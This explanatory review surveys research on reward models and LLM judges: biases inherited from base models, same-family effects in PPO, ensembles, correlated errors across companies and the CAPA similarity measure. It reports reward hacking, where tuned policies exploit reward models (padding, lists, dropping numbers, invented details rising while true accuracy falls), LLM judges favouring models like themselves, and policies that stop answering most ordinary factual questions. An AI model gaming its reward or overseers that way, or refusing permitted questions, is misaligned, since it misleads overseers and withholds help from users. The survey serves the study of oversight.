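The experiments concern leanings, not factual errors. They show that starting weights can affect reward scores even after training on identical labels. A reward model could inherit a factual error from its base model in the same way, but the experiments don't measure how often this happens. Preference data may correct a false claim faster than a leaning, because raters can look the claim up, or may reinforce it if the raters believe it too.

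The title of the 2026 paper attributes the biases to pretraining, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that reward models inherit biases from the models they are built on. Every controlled run started from an instruction-tuned model, so the reward models could have inherited their biases from Meta's and Google's tuning. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, but that evidence comes from one pair of models. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and vocabulary, not just training text.

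*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining text. It compares models that differ in the final part of their pretraining data but, after supervised fine-tuning, perform alike in instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general capability. Identical preference training then reduced their refusals by different amounts, depending on what that final part contained. The effect also appeared in a second model family, and it nearly disappeared as the final part got shorter. Because the study measured refusals in policy models, it supports the general claim that pretraining text can affect later preference training, but not the specific claim about values in reward models.

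### The same question asked of policies

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) independently reached a similar conclusion by studying policies. In one of its short stories about tact, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the language model chooses what a speaker would say from eight options such as "not amazing". A statistical model of polite speech, developed for human speakers, then estimates how much weight the choices give to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker wants to come across.

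Researchers tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods. For every pairing of dataset and method, Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did. Both models gave it more weight when trained on UltraFeedback, AI-labelled data that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, than on Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. But the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge afterwards. This matches the early narrowing and later plateau in the Skywork reward models.

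The agreement between the two studies is encouraging because their measures have almost nothing in common. However, Murthy and colleagues made only one pass through each dataset, and longer training might have brought the models closer. One of their two methods, PPO, uses a separate reward model, and they used the same one throughout, a model based on Llama 3 and trained on parts of both datasets. After PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset had similar values for the balance between truth and kindness that the speaker wants to project, whereas Qwen and Llama still differed on this measure after direct training on the preference pairs. The shared reward model may have caused the similarity after PPO, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

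*Value Drifts* (2025) reports even less change. Three preference-training methods, used with the same two datasets, hardly changed the stances that models had acquired in supervised fine-tuning, such as those on abortion.

In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested the removal of leanings of known strength. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the mix of answers from all Republican to all Democratic. Among the models' answers that sided with either party, the share that sided with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy on preference pairs split evenly between the parties, and each stayed close to where it had started. The formula for the tuned policy predicts this, since an even split makes the score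 gap zero. To bring a strongly partisan copy back to the middle, a clear majority of the pairs had to favour the other party. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a nearly even mix removed the leaning from all eleven copies.

The leanings in this experiment came from recent fine-tuning on at most a few hundred survey questions, and leanings from pretraining may respond differently. The result also shows how policies differ from reward models. If the labels on a question are evenly split, a reward model would learn to score the two answers equally, whatever network it started from, while a policy tuned on the same labels keeps its starting odds between the two answers. An inherited leaning can therefore persist in the policy even when the labels have removed it from the reward.

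### Biases that every family has

Comparing families reveals only the biases on which they differ. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned the same misconception from the web, their reward models would agree about it and the gap would be zero. Likewise, the closing of the gap at 106,000 pairs shows that the two reward models became more similar, but the experiment had no independent standard to show whether they also moved closer to what people want.

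Christian and colleagues tried one such standard in 2025. They used a human ranking from the website EloEverything, where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. They compared it with the rankings of the same ten reward models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The reward models had an average τ of 0.55 with one another but only 0.29 with the human ranking. On average, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model matched the human ranking about 65% of the time.

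Visitors ranked "Universe" first among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" was around 200th for the visitors and around 6,600th for the reward models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content caused the second discrepancy, since mentions of such groups often occur in answers that raters reject. If so, the models learned this bias from labels rather than from pretraining. The visitors were not a representative sample, and their task was different. They saw pictures and chose which item they "rank higher", while the reward models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing. The comparison can't establish which ranking is better, but it shows where the reward models differ from the visitors in the same way.

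There is also weaker evidence that the base models influence the rewards. Most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. Frequent words tend to be more positive, and after a correction for that, the link held in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst", but only two for "best". Christian and colleagues suggest that the base models' word probabilities leak into the reward. This is another form of the λ term, and it would raise the scores of common words in every model family.

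On factual questions, the independent standard is the right answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Three were trained with the same pipeline, starting from different Llama and Qwen models. The study compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, and hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The five included an older model built on DeBERTa, which belongs to neither family.

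## When the reward model and the policy come from the same family

The inherited leanings in the Llama and Gemma experiments are a reason to build the reward model and the policy from different networks. However, Malik and colleagues found in their tuning runs for *RewardBench 2* that reward models closely related to the policy improved it more than higher-scoring reward models with a different starting point. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own model. A reward model built this way probably shares many of the policy's mistakes.

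### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The policy in every run was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues tuned it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, separately with each of 17 reward models. They averaged scores over nine benchmark tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained directly on preference pairs, scores 60.3.

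| Reward model's starting point and data | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu pairs or Tulu and Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu, with Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Tulu pairs or both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

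The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their figures are comparable only within a column.

The nine reward models in the top row all brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, although their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model, had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 but barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based reward model trained on flipped labels, with a benchmark score of 42.0, did as well as the best of them.

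Differences in preference data can't account for this gap, because one Tulu-based and two Llama-based reward models were trained on the same pairs, with the same learning rate, for one pass. The policies tuned with them reached 60.4, 54.5 and 55.8, respectively. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap either.

Malik and colleagues describe this as an effect of lineage, in a narrow sense. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so the experiment compares reward models that share the policy's instruction tuning with ones that share only its pretraining. Reward models built on Qwen or Gemma would have been less closely related to the policy, but they use a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which makes PPO complicated to implement. The evidence for a lineage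 effect comes from one policy and three reward models with a single alternative starting point.

### Why best-of-N sampling did not show the dependence

When the same reward models were used only to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Llama-based ones did best. Across all 113 reward models in the best-of-N test, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven tasks.

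One likely reason is that best-of-N sampling does not update the policy. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting model's answers is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. A kind of answer that the policy writes once in a thousand tries appears among 16 samples only 1.6% of the time, so it is rarely selected even if the reward model greatly overrates it. PPO makes such an answer more likely each time it scores highly, so the policy can learn to write it routinely.

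Best-of-N sampling also ignores the size of the score gap, while PPO depends on it. If the policy gives answer A a probability p and answer B the rest, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is

$$p(1-p)\,\left[r(A)-r(B)\right].$$

When p is 0.3, a reward gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.21, and a gap of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.021. Two reward models with these gaps would always score the same answer higher, but the one with the larger gap gives PPO a signal ten times as strong.

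### Favouring text from the same family

Reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model's family, and some LLM judges show a similar preference. To measure this preference in reward models, Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Since reward models have no common scale, the team ranked the eight answers to each prompt by score and averaged the ranks.

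The Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than the Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and each of the other two groups likewise favoured its own family. These differences were statistically significant. Some of the eight models probably wrote better answers than others, but that alone would not explain the differences, because every reward model ranked the same answers. Training on Tulu's preference pairs, which include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, raised the ranks of Tulu's answers further.

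This favouritism does not necessarily affect tuning. During PPO, all the answers come from one policy, so a bonus that is equal for all of them cancels out of r(A) − r(B). The bonus matters if it is larger for the answers most typical of the family, because the reward then contains something like the λ term, which exaggerates the starting model's existing tendencies. The bonus also matters when a developer uses the reward model to choose between answers from different models.

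### Rewards that follow a model's style

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues looked for bonuses that vary from answer to answer. They asked whether a reward model's scores rise with the likelihood of the text under a particular language model. Raw likelihood would not isolate that model's style, because plain, common phrasing is likely under every model. They therefore compared each model m with a panel of nine others:

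$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y|x),$$

where s is the log-probability of the answer y divided by its length in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. If an answer has a log-probability of −0.50 per byte under Llama and the panel's median is −0.60, then Δs is +0.10, and the answer is unusually Llama-like.

Fein and colleagues computed Δs for 4,800 answers under ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, then correlated it with the scores of five reward models. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Individual correlations reached 0.37, or about 14% of the variation.

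The correlations give little support to the idea that a shared model family explains them. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the base of any of them. The table shows each reward model's correlation with its own base or, for the Llama-based ones, with the instruction-tuned version of that base. It omits the DeBERTa-based reward model, whose base was not among the ten models.

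| Reward model | Own starting family member | Correlation with it | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model correlated more strongly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17) than with its own base. Shared preference data may matter more than shared weights here. Answer quality may also contribute, since answers to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns unusually high probability could simply be better.

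Like the comparison of Llama with Gemma, this measure misses errors common to every family. If all ten models assign the arthritis claim the same probability, Δs is near zero even if the reward model overrates the claim.

### Possible reasons for the advantage

A reward model from the policy's own family might score the policy's typical answers more reliably. The best-of-16 results count against the simplest form of this explanation, because the Llama-based reward models chose better among Tulu's own answers than the Tulu-based ones did. The Llama-based models had also trained on pairs that contained such answers. They may have become less reliable later, as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the failures of long tuning runs to this shift and reports better results from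 correcting the reward model for the current policy's answers. But the shift affects all reward models, and no measurement shows that it affected the Llama-based ones more.

Scores from a related reward model might instead be easier to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that tuning depends on how much the scores vary among a policy's answers to the same prompt, as well as on accuracy. The Llama-based reward models might rank Tulu's answers correctly but with small gaps between the scores. A uniformly smaller scale probably doesn't fully explain the disadvantage, though, because lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove it. The best policy depends on the score divided by β, so that change is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5. Gaps that are small only on certain prompts would be harder to correct this way. Malik and colleagues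 did not report the variances, so this explanation remains open.

Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could also contribute to the advantage of related pairs, but their correlations do not show a consistent preference for the reward model's base.

The Llama-based reward models could also have a weakness unrelated to the policy's family. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with similar benchmark scores tuned the same Qwen3-8B policy, and with one of them the policy's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model that drove a policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept the length stable. It attributes such differences to how easily a policy can exploit the particular reward model. To separate this explanation from the effect of a shared family, a researcher could tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both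 kinds of reward model. If being from the same family matters, the Llama-based ones should now do better.

### A later test with crossed families

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues crossed policies and reward models from different families. They built both from Qwen, Llama and OLMo base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained every reward model on equal shares of answers from all three families, so none had an advantage from seeing only its own family's text. In one set of comparisons, they also gave the Qwen reward model less data so that its accuracy matched the others'. Two larger reward models provided an independent estimate of quality, which they called the gold reward.

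Reward models gave answers from their own family 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more, relative to the gold reward, than reward models from other families did. This agrees with the favouritism in *RewardBench 2*. To find out whether it grew under tuning, Wang and colleagues calculated the share of the improvement that the gold reward did not confirm:

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{reward model}}}.$$

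If the reward model's score rises by 1 standard deviation and the gold reward by 0.6, this share is 0.4.

The reinforcement learning experiments paired Qwen and Llama policies and reward models in all four combinations, with three runs each. At equal distance from the starting policy, the unconfirmed share differed by 0.002 between same-family and cross-family pairs, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101. Sharing a family therefore had no detectable benefit or harm, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. The amount of preference data had a much larger effect. In best-of-64 sampling, increasing it from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs reduced the unconfirmed share from 0.42 to 0.17.

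These results are compatible with those of Malik and colleagues because the two experiments varied different things. Wang and colleagues built their reward models directly on pretrained networks, so a reward model and a policy were related if they shared pretraining. In *RewardBench 2*, all the reward models used for PPO shared the policy's pretraining, and the gap was between reward models whose later training differed. Together, the experiments suggest that any advantage comes from shared instruction tuning, but the difference in model size makes this tentative. Building a reward model on a different base model with the same instruction tuning as the policy could test whether the advantage requires shared pretraining.

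Two other studies suggest that family is not decisive, although neither isolates its effect. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models built on different base models. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's cultural awareness benchmark explained over 60% of the variance in the policies' results. In *DRT* (2026), a study of reasoning about text, images and video, switching to judges from other families hardly changed the policy's final accuracy. However, the new judges' rewards correlated at about 0.94 with those of the original Qwen judge, so they offered little independence.

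### What an average score conceals

The nine tasks in *RewardBench 2* measure whether tuning helped overall, but an average cannot show which errors tuning corrected. Suppose a policy answers 54 of 100 questions correctly, and a reward model from the same family also prefers the wrong answer on 16 of the other 46. If tuning with that reward model corrects 6 of the remaining 30, the score rises to 60, but all 16 shared errors remain. Tuning with a reward model from another family might correct 4 of the 16 and make 2 correct answers wrong, for a score of 56. The first reward model produces the higher score, although only the second corrects any shared errors. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the results for each question and the reward model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

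Related models may well be weak on the same subjects. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, while those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same preference data scored 61.7. The Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics. Reward models built on later versions of Tulu 3 were slightly worse at judging safety than those built on the SFT version, and the Tulu models' own safety performance also declined.

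*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues that the verifier should come from a different family than the policy, because a same-family verifier can only re-weight what the policy already finds likely. But every reward does that under a KL penalty, so a verifier from another family helps only where it scores the right answer higher than a same-family verifier would.

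Wang and colleagues found a case where switching families did not help. They asked 300 factual questions, sometimes with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models scored answers that adopted the suggestion about the same as answers that did not, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for those that adopted it. Reinforcement learning then left the policies' tendency to follow wrong suggestions almost unchanged in all four combinations, as the formula for the tuned policy predicts when the score gap is near zero. The average gold reward rose over the same training.

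The two reward models did differ on questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns. The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher, and policies from both families invented them in 97 to 100% of cases after tuning with it. Tuning with the Llama reward model cut the rate from 83% to 17% for the Qwen policy and from 95% to 30% for the Llama policy. But these policies also stopped answering many ordinary factual questions, with the Qwen policy leaving 67% unanswered and the Llama policy 98%.

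## Ensembles and panels of models

A developer can average the scores of several reward models instead of choosing one from the policy's own family or from another. As with human raters, averaging cannot remove the part of the error that all the models share. Researchers have measured this shared error in ensembles of reward models trained by one team and in panels of finished models from different companies.

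### Ensembles built on one pretrained network

A developer can treat disagreement among the members of an ensemble as a warning that the score is unreliable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which comparisons to show to people, and this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble of language reward models to choose which comparisons to train on, and found no benefit. They copied a single pretrained network of 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of the preference pairs. From every 16 comparisons of summaries, they picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model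 was no more accurate than one trained on 4,096 randomly chosen labels.

Human labels are noisy, which makes it hard to tell whether the ensemble's disagreement was misleading or just not useful for choosing which comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving therefore replaced the raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the exact probability of every label. Across comparisons, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Members that inherit the same mistake agree on it, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it.

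### Five pretraining runs instead of one

A year later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that suspicion directly in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the sample of web text the network processes. For each task, they then tuned each pretrained network five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

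The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out preference pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models each picked the best of 16 summaries from a policy, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a single sample. The average gain was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by reward models from other runs. A second reward model from the same pretraining run therefore confirms some gains that a model from another run does not.

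Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member reward model ensemble. The members of one came from different pretraining runs, while the members of the other shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. They scored the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary sample 90.0% of the time for the ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for the one with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Size mattered about as much as variety, since five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs reached 85.0%, roughly the same as one 3-billion-parameter model.

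The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy has more opportunity to exploit errors. The table shows the average score T5-XXL gave to policies tuned on the helpfulness task with 220-million-parameter reward models. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Source of the reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
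| Five members, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five members, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

As the KL penalty weakened, the policy's performance eventually collapsed under all three rewards. The ensemble whose members were pretrained differently was the most robust. With larger reward models, the collapse mostly disappeared at these penalties, though the ensembles still had an advantage.

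T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, so it could share their errors. PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, was also used to compare answers. Its comparisons also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more cases in which further tuning made the answers worse, which means T5-XXL had rated the answers too highly.

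### Errors that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' answers that no ensemble had prevented. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, and also with three of its five members used alone. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them.

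On the Reddit task, both the length of the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post doubled. Raters had slightly preferred both traits, and tuning amplified that preference. On the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers. Summaries with few specific claims have few chances to be wrong, and every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly. On this task, even ensembles of models with different pretraining improved only slightly on a single model, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

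The team's explanation is that the members of an ensemble disagree usefully near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it, where tuning takes the policy. The five pretraining runs also used the same architecture and sampled from the same collection of web text, and the reward models built on them learned from the same labels. In the earlier formula for averaging raters, adding a seed reduces σ²/m but leaves b² unchanged.

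*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result on how fast averaging improves a reward as the ensemble grows, assuming members are drawn independently from a distribution of approximations to the perfect reward. Separate tuning runs might well count as independent draws, but if the distribution is centred on a wrong reward, the average converges to that wrong reward as more members are added. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the experimental literature. Variety in the ensemble helps, but using different seeds or even different models does not guarantee that their errors will differ once a policy is optimised against them.

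In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average confidence of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, that a solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single evaluator. The panel was not fully external, since one of the four was the model being trained, but the other three were frozen models from other developers and did not stop the decline.

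### The same wrong answers from different companies

Models from different companies differ in more than their random seed, and existing test results can show whether their errors differ too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

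On HELM, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The match rate exceeded the random rate for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

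Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options attract more models than others. Suppose that one wrong option on each HELM question attracts 75% of the models that err and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two models err independently, they would then choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the time, close to the observed 60%. That level of agreement therefore need not mean that the models learned from one another or have similar internals. The cause makes little difference for tuning, though, because a second model that chooses the same wrong option will also score it too highly.

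Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies have a predicted agreement of 0.60, and sharing a company adds only 0.02. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 0.74. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy has the smaller effect. Sharing a company and a base architecture raises the prediction from 0.40 to 0.54, while the same increase in accuracy raises it only to 0.45. Which factor matters more therefore depends on the models and questions in the sample. The link with accuracy makes it harder to assemble a good panel, because the most accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes.

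Company names are also an imperfect guide to lineage. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had published any connection between the models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a later test on a narrow subject, reports an even higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

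### How a shared error becomes a high grade

Kim and colleagues also showed how such overlap distorts grading. They used one model as the judge, marking the other models against its answers. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are then wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of these, the judge marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

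The same judge underrates a stronger model. If the model gets 90 questions right, including all 80 that the judge gets right, the judge marks the other 10 correct answers as wrong and accepts 6 of the model's 10 errors, for a grade of 86. On both leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrate more accurate ones. A policy tuned on such grades gets credit for repeating the judge's mistakes but not for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

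### Correlations that come from the questions

Other measurements are even higher but need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome enters both models' errors, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any false belief. Some of the models may also have known some outcomes from their training data.

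*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few questions with enormous answers inflated it, and more robust measures gave 0.64 to 0.67. The paper lists three possible causes that such data can't distinguish: knowledge learned from similar text, features of the questions themselves, and mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error.

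The paper also reports that the errors of two samples from one model were practically uncorrelated once the average error for the question and run was removed. Asking one model many times therefore averages out its random variation, but not its typical error on the question.

### CAPA, a measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. A measure of shared mistakes has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), written κₚ:

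$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models with the same average probability of being right would reach. When every question has k options, it is

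$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option if they spread their errors evenly.

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions, commit fully to one option per question, and get 70 right. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, and they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20. Then c_obs is 0.72, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and CAPA is 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 20, CAPA would be about 0.17. Error consistency, an older measure, uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it is 0.52 in both cases.

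A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Like the agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' study, CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so a popular wrong option raises it.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The team calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After the team controlled for accuracy, correlations of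 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

The team also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA corrects for accuracy but still rose with it, which agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues. Models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and using a different network architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to eliminate it. All the models had published weights and dated from early 2025 or before, so the trend may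 not have continued.

### What a weaker supervisor can teach

The same study shows how a supervisor with different errors can help the model it trains. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced, a small model labels data and a larger one learns from the labels. The larger model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The original explanation is that the labels draw out knowledge the larger model already has. Goel and colleagues proposed that the larger model also learns facts or skills that it lacks and the small model has.

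One study paired each of four supervisor models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of three student models, with 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. Each supervisor had first been tuned on the task, so it started out more accurate than its student.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
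| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned all that the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The more similar the supervisor and student were before training, the less the student improved (r = −0.85). Part of this correlation is due to their accuracy gap. Correcting for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, but it was still statistically significant.

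A breakdown of the test questions supports both explanations. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels scored 71.9%, so it must have relied on its own knowledge there. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels scored 42.2%, which suggests that it learned something from the supervisor that correct labels had not brought out.

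This result fits the formula for the tuned policy, because a supervisor can be weaker overall and still be right on the questions that matter for correction. But the students here copied labels rather than learning from a reward, and Goel and colleagues note that their findings are correlational. Proving that a less similar supervisor causes more improvement would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable method for that.

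### Nine judges

Kohli, of Apple, asked how much independent evidence a panel of LLM judges provides. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each item had already been labelled by 100 people, and the majority label was treated as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two hypotheses. As a check on a task closer to reward modelling, the judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

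To find out how independent judges would have performed, Kohli simulated nine judges that made each kind of mistake at the same rates as the real ones, but with each vote drawn separately. Those rates could vary with how much the 100 people disagreed about an item.

| Dataset | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
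| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
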